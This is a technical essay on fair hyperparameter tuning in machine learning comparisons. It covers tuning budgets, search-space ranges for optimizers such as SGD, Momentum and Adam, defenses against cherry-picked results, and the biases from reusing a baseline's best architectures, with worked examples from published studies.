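Zhang and Zhao then repeated the comparison on 143 of the data sets. They chose models on validation data, had a separate process enforce the deadline and gave each system the same five cores. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, compared with 28.0% for FLAML and 27.3% for AutoGluon, and none of its head-to-head differences from the other systems was statistically significant. The original differences had been significant, with p-values as low as 10⁻⁴⁵, but a significance test does not correct for one system getting more time.

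To separate the two errors, they scored the same searches on 104 data sets, selecting once on test data and once on validation data. Orcetra won on 37.5% of the data sets with test selection and 32.7% with validation selection, so selecting on test data raised its win rate by 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal compute.

I'd put less weight on that second figure than on the first, because they reached it by elimination.

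The re-run also changed the number of cores per system and the amount of training data, and either change could have affected the ranking. An earlier experiment with a 30-second limit doesn't fit the explanation well. In that experiment, Orcetra and FLAML ran one data set at a time and had nearly equal median times, 30.0 and 31.3 seconds, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of the data sets.

A busier machine can also make a change to the code look like an improvement. Zhang and Zhao re-ran 131 of the data sets to test a new step that combined Orcetra's best models. The step never produced the winning model, and Orcetra's scores were the same as before on 117 of the data sets. But the machine was under a heavier load, and AutoGluon did worse than before on 88 data sets and FLAML on 59. Orcetra's share of wins rose because its competitors fitted fewer models in the same 60 seconds.

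### AI agents that rewrite the training method

The new method may also come from an AI agent, a language model that edits and runs code by itself. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm. An agent gets four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm, and can check its ideas on a substitute for the real test that takes less compute. The benchmark then runs the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the result. The baseline is the project's original code, run on the same hardware with the same time limit.

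Chi and colleagues scored all ten tasks on a scale where an uninformative model gets 0, the original algorithm gets 0.1 and a perfect score is 1. Across 290 attempts by six systems in 29 configurations, the mean score was 0.166. The best system averaged 0.250, and 124 attempts scored below the baseline.

The 12-hour limit equalizes the training budget but not the tuning budget. The agent has four hours to try changes, and nobody spends four hours tuning the original code for the same test. So a win shows that the agent's code beats the code it started from, but not that the agent found a better algorithm, since some gains could come from ordinary tuning. Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only things like training length, hyperparameters and which checkpoint to keep. These averaged 0.126, while the 122 that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226.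 The stronger systems changed the learning procedure more often, which may account for part of the difference.

A four-hour random search over the original algorithm's hyperparameters would be a useful control. Eimer and colleagues recommend random search as a baseline in most studies of this kind, including versions with two, four or ten times the resources.

The agents' own budgets also differed widely within the same four hours. Among systems run in OpenAI's Codex, the median number of ideas an agent tested rose from 4 at the lowest reasoning setting to 16 at the highest. The median cost per task rose from $1.69 to $34.60, and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.204.

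### Setting the budget

A team can settle most of these questions before it runs anything, in four steps.

1. **Fix the claim.** The claim should name the budget. "The new method has a lower validation loss than the baseline when each gets 100 units of tuning" is something that 25 trials can test. Eimer and colleagues list "our method is better" as a common mistake, because it could mean almost anything.

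2. **Choose the unit that fits the claim, and measure it.** If the claim is about time, the team should stop each search from outside and report how long it actually took. It should report the number of completed trials whatever the unit is. In the running case, the claim about 100 units calls for compute, and a claim about thorough tuning would call for many more trials of the new method.

3. **Count every trial.** This includes crashed runs, runs that the team discarded, and runs borrowed from another method. In the running case, the new method's count starts at 200 units, with 100 of its own and 100 from the baseline. If the team also ran ten full-length trials while getting the new method to work, and used them to choose its ranges, the total is 240.

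4. **Show results at several budgets.** The leader at one budget often isn't the leader at another. In *When to Use Which?* (2026), which compares search algorithms for tuning software, a genetic algorithm started out behind the model-based methods and gradually caught up. On the video encoder x264, it overtook one of the best of them after about 300 evaluations. Rankings also shifted with the budget in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. In the running case, the team could compare the methods at 20, 40 and 100 units, which is 20, 40 and 100 trials for the baseline and 5, 10 and 25 for the new method. It can estimate the scores at the smaller budgets by resampling the trials it already has.

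## Setting the search spaces

The search space determines which configurations a team can try within its tuning budget. If a method's good learning rates lie outside the range being searched, no number of trials will find them. So the team in the running case has to decide which ranges the baseline and the new method can share, and which must be set separately for each.

### Scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters

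Google's tuning guide sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the researcher wants to measure. The researcher tunes the nuisance hyperparameters to compare the scientific ones fairly, and keeps the fixed hyperparameters at one value.

The same hyperparameter can be scientific, nuisance or fixed, depending on the experiment. The activation function is scientific if the question is whether ReLU works better than tanh. It is a nuisance hyperparameter if the question is whether the best five-layer network beats the best six-layer one, and the researcher tries several activation functions at each depth. It is fixed if the researcher studies some other change in ReLU networks only.

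The main rule is to retune the nuisance hyperparameters for each value of the scientific hyperparameter. To learn whether more layers lower the validation error, a researcher tunes the learning rate separately at each depth. With one learning rate for all depths, the comparison would favor whichever depth that rate suited best.

In the running case, the training method is the scientific hyperparameter, with two values. The learning rate, weight decay and each method's other settings are nuisance hyperparameters, which the team must tune for each method. Google's guide recommends treating optimizer settings this way by default, because they tend to interact most with other changes.

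A team with unlimited compute could treat everything except the training method as a nuisance hyperparameter, but with a small budget, each extra one makes the search more likely to miss the good settings. For example, if good configurations fill 10% of a search space, 25 random trials have a 93% chance of including one. If the team adds a hyperparameter that works well only in a fifth of its range, good configurations fill 2% of the space and the chance falls to 40%. Running 100 trials would raise it to 87%. A team with a small budget may therefore do better to fix a hyperparameter if there is evidence that its best value is about the same for both methods.

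### Why identical ranges can be unfair

A shared search space, with the same ranges for every hyperparameter the two methods have in common, works well for hyperparameters that mean the same thing under both methods, such as depth and width. It can fail for the settings of the training method itself. Google's guide warns that two hyperparameters aren't the same just because they have the same name. Adam and Nesterov momentum, a variant of gradient descent, both have a learning rate, but the values that work well typically differ by several orders of magnitude.

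Suitable learning rates can differ widely between optimizers. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues tuned a constant learning rate for three optimizers on the same image network, first over a wide range and then over a narrower one. The narrower range was 0.1 to 1 for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), 0.001 to 0.01 for Momentum and 0.0001 to 0.001 for Adam. A shared range of 0.001 to 1 would have excluded all of Adam's range except its upper endpoint. A shared range of 0.0001 to 1 would have covered all three, but with trials spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of each optimizer's trials would have fallen outside its narrower range.

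The update rules explain part of the difference. SGD changes the weights θ by the learning rate η times the gradient of the loss:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ)

Momentum also repeats a fraction γ of the previous step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ) + γ(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

If the gradient stays the same, Momentum's steps grow until they are 1/(1 − γ) times as long as SGD's at the same learning rate. Momentum with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1 then moves the weights as far per step as SGD with a learning rate of 1.

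For the running case, this suggests the following division.

| Hyperparameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Depth, width | The same for both methods |
| Batch size | The same for both, but tuned for each |
| Learning rate, momentum | Separate ranges |
| Weight decay | Separate, unless both methods apply it in the same way |
| Settings that only the new method has | A range for the new method only |

The table includes batch size because the gap between optimizers can depend on it. Choi and colleagues kept batch size constant for each task and caution that earlier studies found larger gaps in training time at larger batch sizes.

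### When one method includes another

Choi and colleagues say that one optimizer includes another if, for any setting of the other's hyperparameters, it can reproduce the other's updates exactly or as closely as one likes. Momentum includes SGD because the two update rules above are identical when γ = 0.

An optimizer that includes another as a special case does at least as well as the other if the researcher tunes both well enough. Every SGD run is also a Momentum run with γ = 0, so the best Momentum configuration is at least as good as the best SGD configuration on the measure the researcher tunes for. But a search might not find that configuration, because Momentum has one more hyperparameter to tune.

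Adam includes Momentum in a less obvious way. It divides each weight's step by a measure of the size of its recent gradients, plus a small constant, ε, that prevents division by zero. People usually leave ε at 10⁻⁸, but if it is much larger than the gradients, the divisor is about the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like Momentum. The learning rate then has to grow along with ε. To imitate Momentum with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 at ε = 1,000, Adam needs a learning rate of about 1,000, a million times its usual default. Choi and colleagues therefore searched over ε and the ratio of the learning rate to ε, so that changing ε didn't ruin an otherwise good learning rate.

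Such extreme settings might be too hard to find in practice. To check, Choi and colleagues tuned six optimizers on three image tasks and one language task, with 50 or 100 trials per optimizer on each. They tuned nearly all of the optimizers' hyperparameters, along with the learning rate schedule. No optimizer did worse, by more than the error bars, than one it includes as a special case. They estimated the error bars by resampling the trials. The result held for validation error, test error and the number of steps needed to reach a target.

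On a small image task, all six optimizers did about equally well, but on the language task, Adam reached the target error in 60% of the steps Momentum needed. The best value of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across the four tasks. On ImageNet, a variant of Adam called Nadam reached 77.1% accuracy with ε = 9,475, compared with 76.5% for the best published Momentum result with standard image processing.

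### Rankings that changed with the search space

In 2017, Wilson and colleagues compared optimizers, tuning only the learning rate and how it decayed, and found that Adam did worse than simpler methods. Choi and colleagues reran their experiment with VGG, an image network, on CIFAR-10. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, using a grid, Adam and a related method, RMSProp, again had higher test error than SGD and Momentum. When they also tuned Momentum's γ and the ε of Adam and RMSProp, all four had nearly the same test error. This fuller tuning used 24 exploratory trials per optimizer and 16 more in the final search space.

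Schneider and colleagues tuned only the learning rate in their 2019 benchmark. When Choi and colleagues did the same on two of its tasks, Adam did worse than Momentum on an image network, and SGD did slightly better than both on a small language model. After they tuned all of the optimizers' hyperparameters, Adam beat Momentum and Momentum beat SGD.

Suppose the new method in the running case adds a correction to the baseline's updates, and the team can set the correction's strength to zero. The search range for that strength should include zero, which recovers the baseline, or values very close to it. If the new method still clearly loses to the baseline at the same number of steps, the search probably missed the method's good settings.

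The check doesn't apply to a comparison at equal compute. With the correction switched off, the new method might just reproduce the baseline's result using four times the compute, so it can really be worse at equal compute even if it includes the baseline.

### A defense against choosing the space that suits

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated the VGG experiment with SGD, Momentum and Adam in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. When they tuned only the learning rate and kept Adam's default settings, Adam did worst. When they also tuned ε, the three methods performed about the same. So a researcher could have reported that simpler methods beat Adam or that they don't, depending on the search space. A significance test wouldn't reveal this problem, just as it didn't reveal that the film-rating baseline was badly run.

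Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to mislead a reader. The demon can run searches with any settings from an allowed set, discard results it dislikes, and stop after an expected time t. A way of drawing conclusions is deceptive if the demon could reliably convince the reader that A beats B, and could also reliably convince the reader of the opposite.

Their general defense is to conclude that A beats B only if the results support it and the demon couldn't have produced the opposite result within time t. The second condition is usually hard to check directly, so they also propose a defended version of random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion from each group as if it were the whole search. The researcher accepts the conclusion only if all R groups agree on it.

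They prove that the demon can't deceive a reader who uses this procedure if

R ≥ √(t·e^(γK)/K).

Here γ limits how much the allowed sampling distributions can differ. No configuration can be more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. This γ is unrelated to Momentum's γ.

Suppose that t is measured in trials, K is 10 and γ is 0.1. Protecting against a demon with 1,000 trials then takes 17 groups, or 170 trials. R grows only with the square root of t, so protecting against a demon with 100,000 trials takes 165 groups, or 1,650 trials. But the requirement rises steeply with γ. If γ is 1, protecting against the demon with 1,000 trials takes 14,850 trials, many more than the demon has.

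The assumption about γ also requires all the allowed distributions to cover the same configurations. If one search keeps ε at 10⁻⁸ and another tries values up to 10¹⁰, the second includes configurations that the first excludes, and no value of γ is large enough. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the change of search space that started the dispute about Adam. A researcher has to set the ranges first, and the defense then protects against luck and different weightings within them.

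Cooper and colleagues guarantee that accepted conclusions are consistent, but not that they describe the methods' real performance. The procedure can also end with no conclusion, which may be the right answer when two methods perform about equally.

A looser version of the procedure replaces unanimity with a majority vote, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The experiment testing this version used 200 trials per optimizer. It drew 11 trial results at random, recorded the majority's conclusion, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 78.8% of the draws, the majority concluded that SGD didn't beat Adam, and in 83.2% it concluded that Momentum didn't beat Adam. If a reader requires 75% agreement, both conclusions stand. At 80%, only the one about Momentum does, and at 90% neither does.

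Cooper and colleagues chose Adam's ε range by raising ε until performance began to fall, and ended with 10¹⁰ to 10¹². At those values Adam is almost the same as Momentum, which may be why the two were so hard to tell apart.

### The sampling distribution as part of the method

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, so the same update rule with two different distributions counts as two methods. They would like optimizer designers to publish the distribution with the update rule.

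Their reason is that users care how easily they can find good settings. For someone who can run only a few trials, an optimizer that does nearly as well as the best one across almost all of its hyperparameter range is often the better choice.

Since no such distributions existed for SGD or Adam, Teja S and colleagues estimated them. They ran a random search over wide ranges on each task of an existing benchmark and kept the configurations within 20% of the best result. They then fitted a distribution to the values of each hyperparameter in those configurations and used the same distributions on all nine test tasks.

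With these distributions, tuning only Adam's learning rate and leaving its other settings at their defaults was the most reliable choice at every budget. On the classification tasks, this beat tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters, on average, for budgets of up to 16 trials. Averaged over all tasks, the results of tuning all of them came within 2–3% of those from tuning only the learning rate at large budgets. The SGD variants were about 20% worse than Adam with only its learning rate tuned at small budgets and about 10% worse at large ones.

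This seems to conflict with Choi and colleagues' finding that tuning more hyperparameters helps. Teja S and colleagues attribute the difference to the search spaces. Choi and colleagues chose new ranges for each task, which assumes that the researcher knows something about good settings for that task or is able to find out. They acknowledge that their first guesses relied on experience and that the effort behind them is hard to measure.

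But using a single distribution for all tasks has drawbacks too. The one that Teja S and colleagues used for Adam's ε never goes above 1, so a user sampling from it would never try the values in Choi and colleagues' final range for the VGG network, which was 10⁶ to 10¹⁰. Choi and colleagues' study supports claims about what an optimizer can do after someone has adapted the search to the task, while Teja S and colleagues' study supports claims about what a user gets without adapting it.

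Teja S and colleagues fitted their distributions to eight of the nine tasks on which they then compared the optimizers. They did not count this step in the budgets, arguing that people can reuse the distributions on other tasks. All the optimizers had the same advantage, but results on entirely new tasks might be worse.

### Who chooses the ranges

If the distribution is part of the method, the new method's authors have a large advantage, because they know its good ranges best, usually from running it many times before the comparison. They can, without intending to be unfair, give their method a narrow range around settings that worked and give the baseline a wide range or one from an old paper.

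Suppose that for either method the good learning rates span half of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. If researchers search the new method over one factor of ten around them, half of the trials land in the good region, and five trials have a 97% chance of including at least one good learning rate. If they search the baseline over six factors of ten, only a twelfth of the trials land there, and the chance falls to 35%. Although the methods are equally easy to tune and each gets five trials, the new method has an advantage from earlier trials that didn't count toward its budget.

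One remedy is to choose the ranges for both methods with the same procedure and the same number of exploratory trials. Another is to have someone else choose them. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark and sets the search spaces for all the methods it compares. The benchmark tests whether models for time series, such as brain recordings, stay accurate on data from new sources, such as a different machine. Each method gets a random search of 20 configurations, and the whole search is repeated three times to estimate the error. Averaged over five real data sets, ordinary training reached 66.4% accuracy and the best specialized method reached 67.6%.

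A neutral team can still choose ranges that don't suit a method, or run too few trials. VREx, one of the specialized methods, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss, so it is the same as ordinary training when the penalty's weight is zero. It averaged only 59.6%. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues chose configurations using the test data, it averaged 60.6%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary training. By the inclusion argument, a well-tuned VREx shouldn't lose by that much on the measure used to choose its configuration. Its ranges may have left out small penalty weights, or 20 trials may not have been enough to find them.

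### A common learning rate or each method's best

Some researchers run all the optimizers at one learning rate to keep everything else equal. This simplifies the comparison but favors the optimizer that the rate suits best. *Muon-C* (Qing and Li, 2026) allows a comparison of the two approaches. It adapts Muon to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image. Ordinary Muon flattens these filters into a matrix before computing its update, while Muon-C updates a separate matrix for each spatial frequency of the filter.

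They trained the same image generator with each optimizer on CIFAR-10 and on a 32 × 32 version of ImageNet. First they ran every optimizer at a learning rate of 0.0002. Then they tried ten evenly spaced learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 for each optimizer, with one run per rate, and chose the rate with the best final score. The scores below are FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. The chosen learning rates are in parentheses.

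| Optimizer | CIFAR-10, common rate | CIFAR-10, own best rate | ImageNet, common rate | ImageNet, own best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (AdamW on ImageNet) | 3.94 | 3.83 (0.0002) | 13.53 | 13.53 (0.0003) |
| Ordinary Muon | 3.85 | 3.54 (0.0008) | 13.04 | 13.24 (0.001) |
| Muon-C | 3.60 | 3.42 (0.0005) | 12.62 | 12.02 (0.0006) |

The choice of approach changed the margins but not the winner, since Muon-C had the best score in all four columns. On CIFAR-10, the common learning rate was the best one for Adam, but both versions of Muon did better at higher rates. After tuning, Muon-C's lead over ordinary Muon shrank from 0.25 to 0.12. The best rates differed even though Qing and Li had scaled the updates so that the optimizers would take steps of similar size at the same learning rate.

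Even the remaining lead of 0.12 is uncertain. Adam's best rate on CIFAR-10 was the common rate, so its two scores there come from the same setting, yet they differ by 0.11, possibly because of selection noise in the tuned score.

On ImageNet, Muon-C's lead over ordinary Muon grew from 0.42 to 1.22, but ordinary Muon's tuned score was 0.20 worse than its score at a learning rate of 0.0002, which was one of the ten rates in the search. That difference is more than three times the variation that Qing and Li report for either score, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Using the better score reduces the lead to 1.02. A wider search might have reduced it further, because the selected rate, 0.001, was the highest one tried.

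### Checking the ranges

When a hyperparameter's best value lies at the edge of its search range, as it did for ordinary Muon, this suggests that the range is too narrow. Google's guide recommends plotting each trial's validation score against each hyperparameter. If the best trials cluster near one end of the range, the researcher should extend it and search again.

It's better to look at several good trials than at the winner alone. If a search has five hyperparameters and none of them matters, the winner will still lie in the outer tenth of at least one range 41% of the time. But in the same search, the chance that four or more of the baseline's ten best trials lie in the top tenth of a given range is only about 1%.

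Choi and colleagues checked that the best values in all of their final searches were away from the boundaries. Some of their first ranges were far off. For Adam on one CIFAR-10 network, they first searched ε from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, but their final range was 10⁻³ to 10, which doesn't overlap with the first. For SGD on ImageNet, they changed the learning rate range from 0.01–10 to 1–100.

If many trials diverge, the search range probably includes too many unusable values, although a bug can also cause divergence. Choi and colleagues kept drawing configurations until they had a set number of trials that didn't diverge. This helps optimizers that fail often, because their failed trials don't count toward the budget.

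The ranges should be final before the main search begins. A team that keeps widening the new method's ranges until the method wins is doing what Cooper and colleagues' demon does. In the running case, the team could first run ten exploratory trials of the new method, each a fifth of the normal length. These would use 8 of the method's 100 units of compute and leave enough for 23 full trials. Short runs can favor different learning rates from full ones, so the final ranges should extend well beyond the best values the short trials find.

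If the best trials in the main search are still at the edge of a range, the team can treat that search as another exploratory one, widen the range and search again, as Choi and colleagues did in some cases. The team should count the extra trials and apply the same test to the baseline, because widening the range only for the new method would give it more chances to improve.

The team should publish the ranges and the sampling distribution for each method, including whether it sampled on a linear or logarithmic scale. Choi and colleagues list both their initial and final ranges, so a reader can see how much they adjusted each optimizer's search. Cooper and colleagues recommend ranges wide enough to include values where performance starts to get worse. If performance gets worse toward both ends of a range in the published trials, a reader can see that the search didn't stop short of the method's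 best settings.

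## Trying the new method only on the baseline's best architectures

Depth and width mean the same thing under both methods, so a fair search would choose from the same architectures for both. In the running case, the team instead tries the new method only on the architectures from the baseline's k = 10 best trials. These ten architectures form the restricted set.

### The case for the restriction

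This approach is attractive mainly because it saves compute. If the team picked architectures at random, it would use most of the new method's 25 runs on networks that did badly under the baseline and would probably do badly under the new method too.

The restriction also holds the architecture constant, which researchers in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from unlabeled data, often use to justify it. In *One Network Doesn't Rule Them All*, Girish, Dey and colleagues (2022) describe the usual practice of taking a network that does well when trained on labeled images and plugging in a new learning objective. They acknowledge that fixing the network in advance makes it easy to isolate the effect of the objective. But they call the assumption that a good architecture for supervised learning stays good without labels "incorrect and dangerous."

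Finally, restricting the new method to the baseline's ten best architectures can raise its score, even though the restriction seems to favor the baseline and so make a win for the new method more convincing. The new method's best possible score on those ten can't be higher than its best possible score on all the architectures. But the team sees only the best of 25 runs, and 25 runs on architectures that someone has already screened can easily beat 25 runs on unscreened ones.

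Three effects are at work here. Interaction hurts the new method, inherited tuning helps it, and selection noise helps whichever method had more trials.

### Interaction

Suppose there are four architectures, from small (S) to extra large (XL), and each method has one true score on each architecture after its training hyperparameters are tuned.

| | S | M | L | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 84 | 82 | 78 |
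| New method | 79 | 83 | 85 | 87 |

In the full space, the baseline's best score is 84 and the new method's is 87, so the new method wins by 3 points. If the team tries the new method only on the baseline's top two architectures, M and L, its best score is 85 and it wins by 1. If the team tries it only on the top architecture, M, it scores 83 and loses by 1.

Raising k to 3 adds S, which doesn't help. XL is the baseline's worst architecture, so the restricted set leaves it out until k covers every architecture. The restriction does harm here because the two methods have different best architectures. If the new method had scored 3 points above the baseline on every architecture, the restriction would have done no harm at any k.

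### Inherited tuning

Suppose the two methods are identical, there is no noise, and a run's score depends only on its architecture, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the new method gets 25 fresh trials, its expected best score is 25/26, or 0.962. If its 25 runs instead cover the baseline's ten best architectures, they include the best of the baseline's 100, so its expected best score is the same as for 100 fresh trials, which is 100/101, or 0.990.

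This can change which method wins. Suppose the new method scores 1% higher than the baseline on every architecture. With 25 fresh trials it would reach 0.971 on average and lose to the baseline's 0.990, which is the correct result because the baseline does better with 100 units of tuning. If the new method is tried only on the baseline's best architectures, it reaches 1.000 and wins.

Real scores also depend on the training hyperparameters, which the new method doesn't take from the baseline. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, with half of the variance coming from the architecture and half from the training hyperparameters. The baseline's ten best trials then average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, but only half of that lead comes from their architectures. The best of 25 new runs on those architectures is still expected to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared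 with 2.0 for 25 trials over the full search space and 2.5 for the baseline's own 100. In this example, a method identical to the baseline can match or slightly beat it with a quarter of the trials.

A new method benefits more from reusing the baseline's best architectures when the architecture matters more. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives some evidence of how much it can matter. It describes a system in which a language model proposes networks and their training settings. The system kept the first network it had proposed and used 160 evaluations to tune only the training settings. This improved the network on all six tasks, but searching for a better architecture improved the results far more on five of them. On tasks like these, a method that reuses another method's architectures gets most of the benefit of tuning.

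But a ranking of architectures also reflects the settings used to train them. *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters* (2024) retrained networks from NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of scores for thousands of architectures, all trained with the same settings. When it scaled the training hyperparameters to suit each network, the ranking changed and the gaps between networks shrank. In the running case, the baseline's search gave each architecture one trial with random training hyperparameters. Some architectures are probably in the top ten because their learning rate happened to be good, and some good architectures probably missed out because theirs was bad.

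### Selection noise

In the earlier example of selection noise, every configuration is equally good and scores scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the two methods are identical, the best of the baseline's 100 trials will on average beat the best of the new method's 25 by about 0.27 points on validation data, purely by chance. If the team reruns both winners with new seeds, the expected gap is zero.

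This is unrelated to architectures and would also happen in a full-space search. The restriction makes it easier to overlook, because both methods appear to be compared on the same ten networks.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found the same problem in papers about automatic network design. Most of the papers they reviewed reported only the best architecture, presumably from a single run of the search. They wrote that the "high variance of extremal statistics" made it hard to tell what each paper's new idea had contributed. A plain random search that stopped weak runs early reached 2.85% test error on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.89% published for a leading specialized method. A gap of that size between two best architectures is weak evidence about which search is better.

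Noise in the baseline's scores also reduces how much the new method gains from starting with the baseline's best architectures. If half of the variance in those scores is luck, the top ten trials lose half of their apparent lead on average when rerun.

### When each effect dominates

A simple model gives a rough idea of the balance between interaction and inherited tuning. It assumes that each architecture has one fixed score under each method and that both sets of scores follow the same bell curve. The baseline tries 100 random architectures, and the new method then runs on the baseline's ten best. The table gives approximate results for different correlations between the two methods' scores.

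| Correlation between the methods' scores | Chance that the ten include the new method's best of the 100 | New method's expected best on the ten (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 73% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.5 |

With 25 fresh random architectures, the new method's expected best score would be 2.0, so restricting it to the baseline's ten best architectures raises its score unless the correlation is below about 0.3. At a correlation of 0.5, those ten leave out the new method's best architecture half the time, but 25 runs on them still give a higher expected best score than 25 runs on the full space.

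The baseline's best of 100 is 2.5, so an equally good new method with a correlation of 0.5 loses by about 0.3 standard deviations. Whether the restriction is conservative therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is about giving each method 100 units of tuning, the restriction usually overstates the new method's performance, because the restricted search gives more than the fair figure of 2.0. If the claim is about which method is better after thorough tuning, the restriction usually understates the new method's performance, because the restricted search gives less than the fair figure of 2.5.

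Inherited tuning is likely to be the largest effect when the new method is a small variation on the baseline, when good architectures are rare, and when the new method's budget is small. Interaction is the largest when the new method changes something that affects networks unevenly, such as the stability of training or the penalty for size. Selection noise matters most late in a search, when the leading configurations are so close that a quarter of a point can decide the winner. A few extra runs of the winners will remove selection noise, but not the other two effects.

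### Evidence that agreement weakens at the top

Several older studies are relevant to how much architectures and training settings interact, though few compare training methods directly. In *Tunability*, Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018) measured how much six classical algorithms gain from tuning on 38 data sets. For decision trees, two of the settings are the smallest group of examples that the tree may split and the smallest group it may leave at the end of a branch. Raising the first has little effect if the second stays the same. Tuning both together raised the AUC by 0.011 on average, while tuning only one raised it by 0.006 or 0.004, depending on which.

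The gains from tuning each setting alone, 0.006 and 0.004, add up to 0.010, almost the whole joint gain. People sometimes cite such results as evidence that settings interact strongly, but this one is better evidence that both settings are worth tuning. The other pairs of settings gained even less from joint tuning, and none of these algorithms is a neural network.

Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained a small network in all 62,208 configurations of a grid, four times each, on four data sets. The grid covered layer sizes and activation functions as well as learning rate, batch size and dropout. Across all configurations, the rankings on different data sets correlated strongly, but the correlation was weaker among the best 10% and weaker still among the best 1%. They concluded that reusing a good configuration from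 another data set isn't enough to reach top performance on a new one.

Part of this weakening comes from the selection itself. If two sets of normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.9, keeping only the top 10% on one of them lowers the correlation among those that remain to about 0.65, and keeping the top 1% lowers it to about 0.54. The underlying relationship hasn't changed, but the large differences that made it easy to see are gone. Two methods can therefore do badly on almost exactly the same architectures and still rank the top ten differently.

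Klein and Hutter trained everything with Adam, so their study compares data sets and training lengths, not training methods. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) comes closer to comparing training methods. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images that an attacker has altered to fool it. The study trained 6,466 architectures this way and compared them with an earlier benchmark, by Jung and colleagues, which used ordinary training. The two kinds of training ranked the architectures almost identically by accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Within the study's own adversarially trained networks, however, the rankings by accuracy on unaltered images and by accuracy under attack agreed well for lower-ranked networks but differed among the best.

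With a correlation that high, the best architecture for the new method would almost always be among the baseline's top ten, but it often wouldn't be the baseline's best. This is a good reason not to set k to 1.

### Do training methods prefer different architectures?

Dahl and colleagues ran three experiments in which a small change to the network altered the gap between optimizers. One experiment changed the stride (how far a filter moves at each step) in the last block of a Wide ResNet image network trained on CIFAR-10. They chose the best learning rate for each optimizer on each version of the network. The table gives the test error.

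| Optimizer | Standard stride | Changed stride |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | 3.76% | 7.26% |
| AdamW | 4.07% | 4.20% |
| Nesterov with warmup | 3.80% | 3.78% |

Nesterov wins on the standard network but loses badly on the changed one. The new stride raised the largest curvature of the loss surface at the start of training from 32 to 1,052, and Nesterov became unstable at high learning rates. Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, fixed the problem. The interaction was real, but it appeared because the search space lacked warmup. A team whose new method does badly on some architectures should check whether its search space includes the obvious remedy.

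The second experiment added normalization layers to a ResNet with 200 layers. Nesterov could not train the changed network at any learning rate, while AdamW's error rose by about one percentage point. With a limit on the size of the gradients, Nesterov reached about 20.9% error on both versions of the network, well below AdamW's error.

Dahl and colleagues ran 100 random trials of each of four optimizers on two versions of the Transformer, the standard network for language, that differ in where they place one kind of normalization layer. Switching from the newer version to the older one lowered the best translation score (BLEU, higher is better) by 0.26 to 0.52 points for three of the optimizers and by 2.97 for Nesterov, but the order of the optimizers stayed the same.

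These experiments show that the architecture can change which method wins, but not that a restricted search would have missed the new method's best architecture. Without the extra fixes, every optimizer in all three experiments did best on the same version of the network, so a team that chose the best version for the baseline would also have chosen the best one for the other optimizers. A restricted search fails only when the new method's best architecture ranks low with the baseline.

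Private training is a clearer example of that. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide to the technique, the size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so privacy harms larger networks more. *On the Importance of Architecture and Feature Selection* (2022) found that networks of medium complexity were the most accurate under DP-SGD, and that taking privacy into account often led to simpler architectures. In some cases the difference was big enough to change which type of network was most accurate. A team that compared DP-SGD with ordinary training only on the networks that worked best with ordinary training would have overstated how much accuracy is lost to privacy. The guide also reports an argument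 from 2021 that researchers should redesign the network for private training instead of reusing one that works well without it.

Time limits can have the same effect. Zela, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Deep Learning*, trained three sizes of one image network for three hours each. The medium size had the lowest test error, 3.38%, and the largest had the highest, 4.22%, although the largest does much better than the others when trained for very long. A method that needs four times as much compute per step would complete fewer steps under the same time limit, and might do best with a smaller network for that reason alone. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) likewise reported that the best way to enlarge an image network depends on the training regime and on whether the network is overfitting.

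Other results suggest that good architectures carry over fairly well between training objectives, and good settings between networks. *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) trained 500 architectures with labels and with three label-free objectives, and the architecture rankings with and without labels were highly correlated. *FBNetV3* (2020) tuned the training settings for one network and applied them to other common networks, which gained up to 5.7 points of ImageNet accuracy. It also noted that a separate search for each network could do better but would take more compute.

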